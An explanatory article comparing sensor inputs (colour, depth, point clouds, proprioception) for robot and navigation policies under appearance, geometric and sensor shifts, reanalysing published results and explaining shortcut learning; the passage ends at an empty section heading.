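# Which sensors help embodied AI agents generalise when conditions change

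## What is being compared, and what counts as robust?

An embodied agent is a real or simulated robot that acts on its surroundings through a body, such as an arm that clears a table or a wheeled robot that drives to the kitchen. Its sensors supply nearly all its information about those surroundings. In most current research, a policy, which is a neural network trained on data, turns the sensor readings into actions. The first part of the network, the encoder, condenses the raw readings into features. Policies often work in the conditions they were trained in but fail when the lighting, camera, room or objects differ. Researchers call this kind of difference between training and use a distribution shift.

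One possible remedy is to change the input and leave the rest of the policy alone. A designer can replace a colour camera with a depth camera, convert the depth readings into 3D points, or combine several inputs. The change may reduce failures overall, or it may only exchange failures under one kind of shift for failures under another. To tell these outcomes apart, we need some knowledge of what each sensor records.

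### One mug, four kinds of input

Take a robot arm on a table, with a red mug in front of it and a camera beside it.

A colour (RGB) image stores three numbers per pixel, for the strength of the red, green and blue light arriving from that direction. A pixel on the same mug might read (180, 30, 25) under a bright lamp and (90, 15, 12) at dusk. The image captures the mug's colour, the print on its side and the spoon standing in it, but it does not record distance. Documentation from RealSense, a maker of depth cameras, explains that a single pixel fixes only a ray running out from the camera, and the surface could lie anywhere along that ray. A small mug nearby and a large one farther off can fill the same pixels. Colour images therefore hold geometry only implicitly (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *See like a Robot*), and the policy has to infer distance from evidence such as apparent size.

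A depth map has the same grid of pixels as a colour image, but each pixel holds one number, the distance from the camera to the nearest surface. (RealSense cameras output the distance along the camera's axis, which is slightly less than the straight-line distance to an off-centre point.) The map doesn't record colour, so a red mug and a blue mug of the same shape give the same map, and the print on the side doesn't show. Like the colour image, the map covers only surfaces in the line of sight, so the back of the mug is missing from both. Real depth sensors also return no value for some pixels, which leaves holes in the map. An RGB-D camera provides the colour image and the depth map together.

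A point cloud is a list of positions in space, one for each pixel with a usable depth value. Tedrake (2020) points out in *Robotic Manipulation*, his MIT course notes, that a depth reading also implies empty space between the camera and the surface, and that the list of points no longer carries this information. Designers usually thin the list as well. A 640 × 480 camera can yield 307,200 points, but the robot arm in *Text-to-3D Policy* (2026) receives 512, all without colour. In *Hi3R-VLA* (2026), every point has the colour of its pixel. Because "point cloud" can mean points with or without colour, a comparison that does not specify which it used is hard to interpret.

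Proprioception is the robot's measurement of its own body, such as the angle of each joint and how far the gripper is open. Software can compute the gripper's position from the joint angles and the arm's dimensions. Until the gripper touches the mug, these measurements stay the same even if someone repaints the mug, moves it or takes it away, so a policy with only proprioception can repeat a motion but cannot aim it at the mug. Most arms combine proprioception with a camera.

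For robots that navigate, the counterpart is readings of their own position and heading. In *Habitat*, a simulation platform for embodied agents, Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) call an agent without a camera "blind", yet they give it an idealised GPS and compass. These extra inputs can account for much of an agent's performance. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, therefore ask researchers to state every sensory input, including perfect localisation.

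### From a pixel to a point

The step from depth map to point cloud is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that the pixel in column u = 440 and row v = 300 lies on the rim of the mug, and that the depth there is z = 0.80 metres. The calculation needs two facts about the camera. One is its focal length in pixels, here 600, which determines how widely the rays fan out. The other is its principal point, the pixel straight ahead of the lens, here (320, 240). Open3D, a software library for 3D data, gives the formulas as:

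x = (u − cx) × z / fx

y = (v − cy) × z / fy

Here (cx, cy) is the principal point, and fx and fy are the horizontal and vertical focal lengths. The rim is therefore (440 − 320) × 0.80 / 600 = 0.16 m to the right of the camera's axis, (300 − 240) × 0.80 / 600 = 0.08 m below it, and 0.80 m ahead.

These coordinates are relative to the camera, so the arm's software rotates them into the robot's axes and adds the camera's position. Suppose the camera faces the same way as the robot and sits directly beside the base, 0.30 m to its left and 0.18 m above the table. The rim is then 0.80 m ahead of the base, 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 m to its left, and 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 m above the table. *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point Unlocks Spatial and Task* (2026) also subtracts the gripper's position, which comes from proprioception, so that the policy receives the displacement the gripper still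 has to cover.

Now someone slides the camera 0.20 m farther left. The rim moves from column 440 to column 590, and both the colour image and the depth map change. If the software uses the camera's new position, it still places the point 0.14 m to the left of the base. If it uses the old position, it places the point 0.06 m to the right, and the gripper misses the mug by 20 cm. Using a point cloud therefore replaces a dependence on viewpoint with a dependence on calibration. Tedrake warns that even small errors in the camera's position can cause large artefacts in the cloud.

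### Observation, policy and training

*Point Cloud Matters* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of inputs for robot arms, writes the observation as o = h(s). The state of the world, s, includes the position, shape and colour of everything in the scene, and h is the sensor, treated as a function that turns the state into a reading. The policy π uses the observation to choose an action a, so a = π(o) = π(h(s)).

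A policy must therefore treat two states alike if they give the same observation. An ideal depth camera gives the same observation o for a red mug and an otherwise identical blue one, so repainting the mug cannot disturb a policy that runs on depth alone. But that policy also cannot obey an instruction to fetch the red mug. A policy with colour can, but it can also come to rely on a spurious cue, such as a tablecloth that happened to lie under the mug throughout training.

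Policies mostly come from one of two training methods. In imitation learning, people or scripts demonstrate the task and the network learns to reproduce their actions. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the network to make the demonstrated action as probable as possible given the observation. *AxisGuide* (2026) describes it as the common way to train policies that act from camera images. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Savva and colleagues, for example, rewarded the agent at each step with the number of metres it had moved closer to the goal, minus 0.01 for the time spent, plus 10 on arrival.

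Both methods reward whatever works on the training data, and neither by itself penalises a policy for depending on a feature that will later change.

### Three kinds of shift

An appearance shift changes colour, texture or lighting but not shapes or positions, such as when someone repaints a mug or the sun goes down. A geometric shift changes the layout, an object's shape or position, or the camera's position, such as when someone moves the mug 20 cm to the left or replaces it with a taller one. A sensor shift is a change in the measuring device itself, such as a noisier depth camera or a knock that makes the stored calibration wrong.

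In the notation above, repainting or moving the mug alters s, and a noisier sensor alters h. Moving the camera also alters h, but it counts as a geometric change here because its effect on the image resembles that of moving objects. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies changes by whether the correct action changes. It therefore groups a new viewpoint with new lighting as a purely visual change, while a moved mug is both visual and behavioural, because the arm has to reach somewhere else.

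When choosing sensors, it helps to ask whether a change affects what the robot should do. When only the paint changes, the best input is one that stays constant. When the mug moves, the input must change too, or the policy will fail. The policy must then respond correctly to a reading it may never have met in training, and the choice of sensor alone can't ensure that.

The table shows which inputs change in four cases, on the assumption that the depth sensor is perfect except in the last column.

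| Input | Mug repainted | Mug moved | Camera moved, new position known | Depth readings noisier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB image | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Depth map | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Point cloud without colour, in robot coordinates | same | changes | same positions, but a different side of the mug is visible | changes |
| Proprioception | same | same | same | same |

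The entries marked "same" for depth overstate its robustness on real hardware. Tedrake notes that errors in depth readings depend on the lighting and the object's material. A coat of glossy paint can therefore change the depth map too.

Simulation-to-reality transfer often combines all three shifts. Researchers train a policy in a simulator, where practice is fast and breaks nothing, and then run it on a physical robot. The robot's surroundings look different and are laid out differently, and its sensors are imperfect.

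### Success rate and SPL

The simplest score, and usually the main one for robot arms, is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task. Its precision depends on the number of attempts. Lee and colleagues ran 20 trials per task on their real robot, which is typical for such work, so each success is worth five percentage points. If the true success rate is 50%, a score from 20 trials will typically differ from it by about 11 points through chance alone (one standard error).

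For navigation, Anderson and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, success weighted by path length, or SPL. The agent must first announce that it has arrived. An agent that merely passes the goal, without registering that it has got there, fails. Each success then earns the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route actually taken, each failure earns zero, and SPL is the average:

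SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

In this formula N is the number of attempts, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route and pᵢ is the length of the route taken. Suppose an agent makes four attempts. It travels 10 m when the shortest route is 10 m (score 1), 16 m when the shortest is 8 m (0.5) and 8 m when the shortest is 6 m (0.75), and on the last attempt it never arrives (0). Its SPL is 2.25 / 4, or about 0.56, while its success rate is 0.75. Agents that behave quite differently can have the same SPL. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts, taking the shortest route each time it does, scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary.

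### Three ways to score generalisation

Either measure can serve to score generalisation, and there are three common ways to do it. The plainest is the score in the new setting. Many papers report the drop instead, meaning the score in the old setting minus the score in the new one. The remaining option compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same sensors but trained in the new setting. They need not agree. Here are two agents with invented success rates:

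| | Old setting | New setting | Drop | Reference agent in new setting | Shortfall against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 65% | 5 points |
| Agent B | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 75% | 25 points |

Agent A succeeds more often than Agent B in the new setting, although B has the smaller drop and would seem more robust by that measure. A also comes within five points of an agent trained in the new setting with the same sensors. Most of A's drop arose because the new setting is harder with those sensors. B loses a lot from having trained in a different setting, but this isn't visible in its small drop. The drop can even be zero for an agent that fails everywhere.

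*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift outside robotics, makes the general argument with images of wheat fields. In some regions wheat grows more densely, making individual heads harder to pick out, so a model would score lower there even if it had trained only on images from those regions. Isolating the effect of the shift requires holding the test data fixed and varying the training data. A fair reference model needs about as much training data from the new setting as the original model had from the old. None of the *WILDS* datasets could supply that much, so the benchmark instead uses models trained on a mixture of old and new data where feasible.

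The disagreement also appears in real results. Savva and colleagues trained agents in scanned buildings from Gibson and tested them in Matterport3D, whose scenes are larger. The depth agent's SPL fell from 0.79 to 0.68, and the colour agent's from 0.46 to 0.40. Judged by the drop, the colour agent is more robust, although it does far worse in both sets of buildings. The reference agent, a depth agent trained in Matterport3D itself, reached only 0.54 there, 0.14 less than the depth agent trained in Gibson. Savva and colleagues think the smaller scenes gave the Gibson agents easier practice and more frequent rewards early in training. If so, the reference score is low more because Matterport3D is hard to train in than because of any limit of the depth sensor.

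## Do navigation agents with depth transfer better to new buildings?

The Gibson and Matterport3D scores come from an experiment in which Savva and colleagues trained and tested agents with four different sets of sensors in both collections of buildings. Depth agents navigated unfamiliar buildings far better than colour agents, but when agents trained in Gibson moved to Matterport3D, the depth and colour agents lost about the same share of their scores. The full results therefore support a narrower claim than the abstract's conclusion that only agents with depth sensors generalise across datasets.

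### The Habitat experiment

The task was point-goal navigation. The agent starts at a random spot in a building it has never visited, facing a random direction, and receives the coordinates of a target but no map. It can turn 10 degrees left or right, move 0.25 m forward, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 0.2 m of the target in at most 500 actions. The simulated body is a cylinder 1.5 m tall and 0.2 m wide, which can slide along a wall after hitting it.

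The ideal GPS and compass gave every agent, including the blind one, the direction and distance to the target at all times. The RGB agent also had a forward-facing camera of 256 × 256 pixels, the depth agent had an exact depth map of the same size from the same position, and the RGB-D agent had both. The agents otherwise shared the same design, with a small image encoder of three convolutional layers (which scan the image for local patterns) and a memory that carries information from one step to the next. Savva and colleagues trained each agent with reinforcement learning for 75 million steps, 15 times as many as in the earlier studies they were revisiting, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

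Gibson supplied 72 buildings for training and 10 for testing, and Matterport3D supplied 58 for training and 18 for testing. The shortest route to the target averaged 7.0 m in the Gibson tests and 13.2 m in the Matterport3D tests. Savva and colleagues discarded most of the routes that ran almost straight to the target, because such routes inflated every score.

No test building appeared in training, even when both came from the same dataset. An agent's score in its own dataset is therefore already a score in new buildings, and the cross-dataset tests add a change in the kind of building. Savva and colleagues report these average SPL values:

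| Agent | Trained in Gibson, tested in Gibson | Trained in Gibson, tested in Matterport3D | Trained in Matterport3D, tested in Matterport3D | Trained in Matterport3D, tested in Gibson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| RGB | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Depth | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| RGB-D | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

### Do only depth agents generalise?

In the move from Gibson to Matterport3D, the RGB agent kept 87% of its SPL, the depth agent 86%, the blind agent 81% and the RGB-D agent 76%. If generalising means keeping one's score when the buildings change, depth gave no advantage in this direction, and the RGB-D agent, which also had a depth sensor, lost the largest share.

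The blind agent has no camera, so the change in the buildings' appearance cannot have affected it, and its fall from 0.42 to 0.34 must come from the longer routes and different floor plans. The RGB agent fell by only 0.06, so these two columns show no sign that unfamiliar colours and textures hurt its performance.

The RGB agent may have had little visual skill to lose. In Gibson it beat the blind agent by 0.04, which is less than the spread between its training runs (±0.055). Savva and colleagues suspect that the two agents scored so similarly because both had GPS. An agent that steers mainly by GPS and compass can keep most of its ability in any building where those sensors still work.

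Transfer in the other direction, from Matterport3D to Gibson, supports the headline claim better. Routes in Gibson are shorter, and the blind, depth and RGB-D agents trained in Matterport3D all scored slightly higher there than in Matterport3D. The RGB agent's score fell from 0.30 to 0.25, below the blind agent's. We would expect this if unfamiliar images misled the RGB agent, but the fall is no bigger than the spread between RGB runs in Gibson, so it is weak evidence on its own.

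Subtracting the blind agent's score gives a rough measure of what each camera contributed. For agents trained in Gibson, depth added 0.37 in Gibson and 0.34 in Matterport3D. For agents trained in Matterport3D, it added 0.29 there and 0.28 in Gibson. The RGB agent's lead over the blind one never exceeded 0.06. The headline and the equal percentages can both fit the same data because the benefit of depth carried over almost fully to the other dataset, while colour had brought almost no benefit to begin with.

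In Matterport3D, agents trained in Gibson scored higher than the reference agents, which were trained in Matterport3D itself. This was true with every set of sensors, not only depth. Even blind agents scored 0.34 when trained in Gibson, against 0.25 when trained in Matterport3D. Blind agents receive no images, so better images in Gibson can't be the whole reason, which supports the idea that Gibson was easier to practise in.

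The comparison is more useful in Gibson, where the reference agents are strong. Training in Matterport3D instead of Gibson lowered the depth agent's score by 0.23 SPL and the RGB agent's by 0.21. The depth agent lost 29% of its reference score and the RGB agent lost 46%. This favours depth, although some of both losses must come from Matterport3D being harder to learn in with any sensor.

So the experiment gives a good reason to prefer depth for a simulated robot with perfect positioning and this amount of training. It doesn't show that depth makes an agent less sensitive to a change of dataset. It also doesn't show that colour agents cannot generalise, because the ones tested had hardly learned to use their cameras.

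### Why the colour agent did so badly

Savva and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that point-goal navigation only requires reasoning about free space, which a depth map shows directly. An RGB agent has to work out where it can move from floors, edges and shading. The blind agent collided most often, the RGB agent less often, and agents with depth least often, which fits this explanation.

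The second explanation is overfitting. Houses look very different from one another, so a colour image gives the network many details that identify a training house but don't help in a new one. (The next section discusses why removing such details can help.) The RGB-D results also suggest overfitting, since that agent received colour as well as everything the depth agent received, yet scored between 0.09 and 0.15 lower in every column.

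Another possible explanation is that the agents with colour had not finished learning. Distinguishing this from overfitting would require scores from both the training buildings and new ones, but the table covers only new buildings. When Savva and colleagues extended training to 800 million steps, the order of the sensors stayed the same, and the RGB agent still led the blind one by only 0.06 in Gibson and 0.03 in Matterport3D. Longer training alone was therefore not enough to make the camera useful.

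The design also favoured depth in two ways. First, an encoder with three convolutional layers may be large enough to find a gap in a depth map but too small to find one in a photograph. Second, the depth readings were perfect. When Savva and colleagues added random noise to them without retraining the agent, its SPL on Gibson's validation buildings fell by 0.13, and with a different noise setting it fell to just 0.12. The table therefore shows the advantage of a depth sensor that no real robot has. A later section covers imperfect depth sensors and tests on real robots.

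### What 2.5 billion steps changed

In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) tested how well agents could learn the same task. They used DD-PPO, a method for spreading reinforcement learning over many graphics processors, to train agents on 64 processors for 2.5 billion steps in under three days. This was about 33 times as many steps as in the main Habitat experiment. They also used much larger image encoders, but kept the same actions and the ideal GPS and compass.

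The agent that they call RGB-D received only depth, because Savva and colleagues had found that depth alone worked best, so it is listed as the depth agent in the table below. All the scores come from Gibson buildings that the agents had not seen in training.

| Agent | SPL, validation buildings | SPL, test buildings | Success rate, test buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.729 | 0.676 | 94.7% |
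| RGB | 0.929 | 0.920 | 97.7% |
| Depth | 0.969 | 0.948 | 98.0% |

The gap between the depth and RGB agents was 0.33 SPL in Gibson, but here it is about 0.03 on the test buildings. Their success rates are almost equal, and most of the remaining gap comes from slightly longer routes. The RGB agent also beat the blind agent by 0.24, so it had learned to use its camera.

However, the RGB agent needed more training buildings than the depth agent to reach nearly the same score. Wijmans and colleagues found it crucial to train the RGB agent on 332 Gibson scans, including poorly reconstructed ones, for variety in layout, and on all 90 Matterport3D buildings for variety in appearance. With these 422 buildings, it scored 0.920 on the test set. A depth agent with a smaller encoder scored 0.917 after training on only 72 Gibson buildings.

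We can't say which change mattered most for the RGB agents, because Wijmans and colleagues enlarged the encoder, added buildings, lengthened training and rescaled the colour channels without reporting an RGB agent for each change separately. Longer training is unlikely to have been the main one, given the 800-million-step run by Savva and colleagues.

The depth agent also benefited from training on more varied buildings. Adding Matterport3D to its 72 training buildings raised its test score from 0.917 to 0.941. Adding the poorly reconstructed Gibson scans instead raised it to 0.944, even though the test buildings were all good reconstructions. Depth maps leave out paint and wallpaper, but an agent that uses them still needs to train on enough different floor plans.

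Route length accounts for much of the blind agent's high average of 0.676, which is well above the RGB agent's 0.46 in the Habitat experiment. Most routes in the validation set were between 2 and 12 m, and on the short ones an agent can often reach the target by turning towards it and walking. On routes of 20 to 25 m, the blind agent's SPL was about 0.3, against 0.95 for the depth agent. An average over mostly short routes therefore greatly understates how much a camera helps. Route length also complicates any comparison between Gibson and Matterport3D, where the routes were nearly twice as long.

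An agent without a map can come within 5% of the shortest route in a building it has never entered. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that it has learned regularities in the floor plans of homes and offices. If so, some of its skill depends on new buildings having layouts similar to the old ones, and a depth sensor doesn't help when they don't. One scan in their tests had a whole wall missing, and an agent that entered that spot almost never got out.

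*DD-PPO* also offers limited evidence on transfer because it tested agents only in Gibson. Its RGB agent had trained on every Matterport3D building, so that dataset could not serve as an unseen one. The similar results for colour and depth also depend on perfect positioning. Without GPS and compass, an RGB agent scored 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

### Depth against colour in 2026

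The more recent *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* (Berger, Winter and Flohr, 2026) adapts LLaVA, a vision-language model pretrained on ordinary images, to plan short routes for a wheeled robot. The planner receives an image and the goal's 3D position, and outputs five waypoints and an estimated probability of collision. Its training used maps of the simulated surroundings instead of demonstrations, with penalties for passing close to obstacles, failing to approach the goal and moving jerkily.

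For the sensor comparison, Berger and colleagues trained one version on depth images and another on colour images from the same 12 simulated environments. (They had 18 in total, but six lacked colour images.) They then tested both in two environments that neither had seen. One was an interior with hallways and furniture, the other a forest with a building in the middle, and each had two test scenarios. The SPL scores were:

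| Model | Indoors, scenario 1 | Indoors, scenario 2 | Forest, scenario 3 | Forest, scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 0.857 | 0.882 | 0.000 | 0.636 |
| Depth | 0.937 | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.894 |

In the two indoor scenarios, the depth model outscored the RGB model by a modest 0.08 and 0.04. In one forest scenario the gap was 0.26, which Berger and colleagues express as a relative gain of 40.1%. In the other, scenario 3, the RGB model never reached a goal. Averaged over all four scenarios, the depth model scored 0.92 and the RGB model 0.59, but scenario 3 produces much of that difference. Without it, the averages are 0.92 and 0.79.

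Berger and colleagues attribute the RGB model's poor scores to it predicting a high risk of collision on ground that was free to cross, often because it mistook shadows for obstacles. A shadow changes the ground's colour but not its shape, so this is a failure under appearance shift, and a depth map avoids it because it doesn't record shadows. The Habitat results did not reveal such a mechanism. However, the diagnosis is based on inspected examples. The one they illustrate comes from an indoor scenario where the RGB model still scored 0.857, and they don't report how many forest failures involved shadows.

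The pretrained encoder complicates the result. Berger and colleagues used CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, and kept it frozen throughout. Depth won even though we might have expected CLIP to favour the colour model, because CLIP was trained on photographs and the depth map had to be copied into three channels to match their format. But freezing the encoder also prevented the colour model from learning new visual features to tell shadows from obstacles. *DD-PPO*, by contrast, trained its colour agent's encoder on the navigation task itself, in hundreds of buildings.

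Berger and colleagues tested in two environments and four scenarios and did not report variation between training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, this is a second case in which the sensor changed while the training environments stayed the same, and depth performed better in all four scenarios. The gap may also depend on the number of training environments, since the colour model had only 12 and colour agents in the earlier work improved greatly when they had 422. Berger and colleagues also ran the depth planner on a physical robot, but without a colour version for comparison.

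### Contrary evidence from object search

In object-goal navigation the agent receives the name of an object, such as a microwave, and has to find one. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Nav-R²*, report a colour-only agent that does better than two depth-using systems on this task when the kind of object is new. All the tests take place in unfamiliar buildings. They differ in whether the agent met the object category in training. These are the success rates for selected systems in their comparison:

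| System | Input | Categories seen in training | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nav-R² | RGB | 45.6% | 44.0% |
| Nav-R1 | RGB and depth | 58.4% | 42.2% |
| MTU3D | RGB and depth | 55.0% | 40.8% |
| DAgRL | RGB | 41.3% | 18.3% |
| VLFM | RGB, depth and odometry | 35.2% | 35.2% |

(Odometry is an estimate of the robot's own movement.) Xiang and colleagues suspect that the extra depth input, together with more kinds of training data, led Nav-R1 and MTU3D to overfit to the objects they had seen. The first three rows fit that suspicion, but the last two don't. DAgRL uses only colour and loses more than half its success rate on unseen categories, while VLFM uses depth and its success rate doesn't drop. The systems also differ in their architecture, training data and training method, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to the sensor alone.

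The advantage of Nav-R² on unseen categories is also small. Its success rate is 1.8 percentage points higher than Nav-R1's, but its SPL is lower, at 18.0% against 20.1%. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the point-goal findings apply to every kind of navigation. An agent needs to know where it can walk to reach a set of coordinates, but to find a microwave it must also recognise one. Recognising a new category probably depends more on what the model learned from images and text than on whether it has a distance reading for each pixel.

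Newer tests are also much harder than point-goal navigation in Habitat. *NavVerse* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests existing agents in simulated homes, streets and routes between the two, with physics that lets a robot fall over. Wu and colleagues criticise indoor benchmarks that let agents slide along obstacles, as Habitat did. Uni-NaVid, which Xiang and colleagues list as colour-only, was the best system at finding objects, but it succeeded in just 11.6% of attempts. A system that builds a map succeeded in 6.4%, but had a lower collision rate (0.21 against 0.31). Because Wu and colleagues compared whole systems, these differences can't be attributed to particular sensors. However, the more successful system also collided more, and a comparison of sensors that reports only SPL could miss a difference of that kind.

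## Why can an agent that sees less generalise better?

In the Habitat experiment, agents with depth and colour scored lower in every test than agents with depth alone. Extra information can't hurt an ideal learner, which can ignore it, but ordinary training doesn't penalise a policy for using features that will later change. Removing a sensor can help because it prevents the agent from learning some of the policies that rely on those features.

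### What a sensor can guarantee

We can split the state of the world, s, into task-relevant factors, u, which determine the right action, and irrelevant factors, v, which are everything else. If the task is to pick up a mug, u includes the mug's position and shape, and v includes the colour of the tablecloth. In the notation introduced earlier, the action is a = π(h(u, v)).

Suppose that the sensor's reading doesn't change when v changes, so that h(u, v) = h(u, v′) for any two values v and v′. Then the action can't change either:

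π(h(u, v)) = π(h(u, v′))

If the sensor reading doesn't change with v, no policy's response changes with v either, even if the policy is badly trained or has random weights. If the reading does change, the policy may still give the same action for both readings, but only if it has learned to do so, which depends on the training data.

An agent might learn to reach for a mug from 100 demonstrations. In 50 of them, the mug is on the left of the table, on a green cloth. In the other 50, it is on the right, on a white cloth. One possible policy locates the mug and reaches for it. Another reaches left when the cloth is green and right when it is white. Both reproduce the demonstrations equally well, so they have the same training loss, but only the first still works after someone swaps the cloths. With a colour camera, training may produce either policy or a mixture of the two. An ideal depth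 camera doesn't record the cloth's colour, so a policy that sees only its images can't depend on that colour.

Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for reliance on cues like the cloth. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a learned policy's actions depending on v as well as u. It can arise when u and v are not independent in the training data (p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v)).

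The correlation makes a shortcut possible, but it doesn't explain why a network would rely on the cloth rather than the mug. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, add that a network can rely on a cue because it is easier to learn, even when the relevant feature predicts the action better. Xing and colleagues support a similar idea with a simple linear model, in which the gradient for each input at the start of training is proportional to its covariance with the right action. An input that varies over a wider range therefore has more influence early on. A new tablecloth changes far more pixels than a small shift in the mug's position does.

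The same equation shows the downside of removing a sensor. If the remaining sensors don't capture part of u, the policy must give the same action in two states that need different actions. Which factors belong to u depends on the task. For example, the mug's colour becomes part of u when the instruction is to fetch the red mug.

### How irrelevant factors come to predict the action

Pairings like that of green cloths with the left side of the table can arise by accident when researchers merge datasets from different laboratories. Open X-Embodiment combines many smaller datasets, each with its own robots, cameras, surroundings and tasks, into a collection of more than a million robot episodes. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of these sub-datasets and found that, of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one. In a collection like this, the background can reveal which sub-dataset an episode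 comes from, which narrows down the task. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset.

Their theory measures this kind of correlation with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(u) is the uncertainty about u in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing v reduces that uncertainty. Dividing by the average of the two entropies gives a normalised score:

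Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

The score is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

We now merge two sub-datasets. We assume that each supplies half the data, that u and v are independent within each, and that the two share no values of u or v. For example, each mug position and each camera angle occurs in only one sub-dataset.

The uncertainty about u in the merged data is then the average uncertainty within the two sub-datasets, plus one bit for which sub-dataset the example came from. The same is true of v. The mutual information is exactly one bit, because v reveals the sub-dataset and, within it, says nothing more about u. If C is the sum of the four entropies (for u and for v in each sub-dataset), then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and the score becomes:

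Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

Suppose each laboratory uses two mug positions and two camera angles, all equally often. Each of the four entropies is 1 bit, so C = 4 and the score is 4/8 = 0.5. With eight positions and eight angles per laboratory, each entropy is 3 bits, so C = 12 and the score is 4/16 = 0.25. With one position and one angle per laboratory, C = 0 and the score is 1, which means the camera angle predicts the position perfectly.

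Xing and colleagues conclude that more variety within each sub-dataset weakens the spurious correlation. But the mutual information is one bit in all three cases, and only its share of the total falls. With eight angles per laboratory, a policy that can identify which laboratory an angle belongs to can still rule out half of the positions. That one bit is a quarter of the information needed to determine the mug's position, instead of half. The shortcut still exists, but it is less useful and probably harder to learn, since the policy has to sort 16 angles into two groups.

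Overlap between the sub-datasets reduces the mutual information. Suppose one camera films only a banana and the other only an apple, so the score is 1. If both cameras then also film a pear, and the pear makes up half of each sub-dataset, the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.5 and the score falls to 0.4. Xing and colleagues derive a general upper bound that falls as the overlap grows, but their proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose one laboratory puts the mug on the left 90% of the time and uses a high camera 90% of the time, while the other does each only 10% of the time. Every value then occurs in both sub-datasets, so the bound is 0, but the actual score is about 0.32.

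The formula also assumes independence, which Xing and colleagues consider approximately valid because laboratories collect data under controlled conditions. But they also found sub-datasets that violate this assumption. In one, people moving in the background changed the scene at the same time as the task changed. In another, each scene had its own tasks. The formula understates the correlation in such data.

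### Experiments with viewpoint as the cue

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl's starting position varied between tasks, and each instruction named that position. The camera angle was irrelevant to the task, but they built training sets in which one range of angles always appeared with one group of bowl positions, and a second range with another group. They then tested each policy with these pairings swapped. A policy that used the camera angle to decide where to reach would go to where the bowl had been in training instead of where it was now.

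The three policies tested were Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction, and MiniVLA and π0, which are vision-language-action models (VLAs). VLAs are built on a pretrained vision-language model and output robot actions from images and an instruction. π0 had already been trained on large robot datasets. When the two ranges of angles were narrow or far apart, all three policies failed completely on the crossed combinations. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together raised success above zero. The policies stopped reaching for the wrong place before they could complete the right task.

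Xing and colleagues chose the angles to cover the region where behaviour changes, so their results support the predicted direction but don't measure how often ordinary datasets fall on the bad side of the change.

More variety can also make generalisation worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success on the crossed combinations fell to zero. Pairing tasks with viewpoints broke the independence assumption, because the viewpoint identified the task within each sub-dataset.

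Xing and colleagues found the same problem on a physical arm. A camera on the left filmed 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, and a camera on the right filmed 20 with a snack bag. Both bags were always on the table. After fine-tuning on these demonstrations, π0 succeeded in only 20% of trials when each instruction was paired with the other camera. Reviewers also scored recordings of the trials, giving 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none. The average was 0.6. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both cameras raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0. Some of that gain may have come from having more demonstrations. But success also rose to 55%, with a shortcut score of 0.15, when they kept the original demonstrations and used an image-generating model to render each one from the other camera's viewpoint.

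### What a depth map leaves in

These policies all used colour images, but a depth camera would not have solved their problem, because moving the camera changes a depth map too. An ideal depth sensor is guaranteed to protect a policy only from changes in what it hides, such as colours and shadows. It still shows table height, room layout, background objects and the camera's viewpoint, any of which can become a spurious cue.

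Suppose that one laboratory has yellow walls and a high table, and another has white walls and a low table. Either feature is enough to identify the laboratory, so each provides the same one bit about the task. A policy trained on colour images might depend on wall colour. A policy trained on depth maps can't, but it can depend on table height instead. The depth policy therefore has the advantage in a repainted room, but at a table of a different height it may fail where the colour policy would have succeeded. This would be a relocated failure, with the sensor change removing a failure under one kind of shift and introducing one under another. Preventing it would require training data that breaks the link between table height and task, or a sensor that also hides table height.

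Unimportant objects cause the same problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a policy for two simulated arms to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table throughout training. When the researchers removed them, the policy's performance dropped drastically, although the task had, if anything, become simpler. Removing the cubes changes the depth map as well as the colour image, so a depth sensor would not necessarily have prevented the drop.

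### When an extra input makes a policy worse

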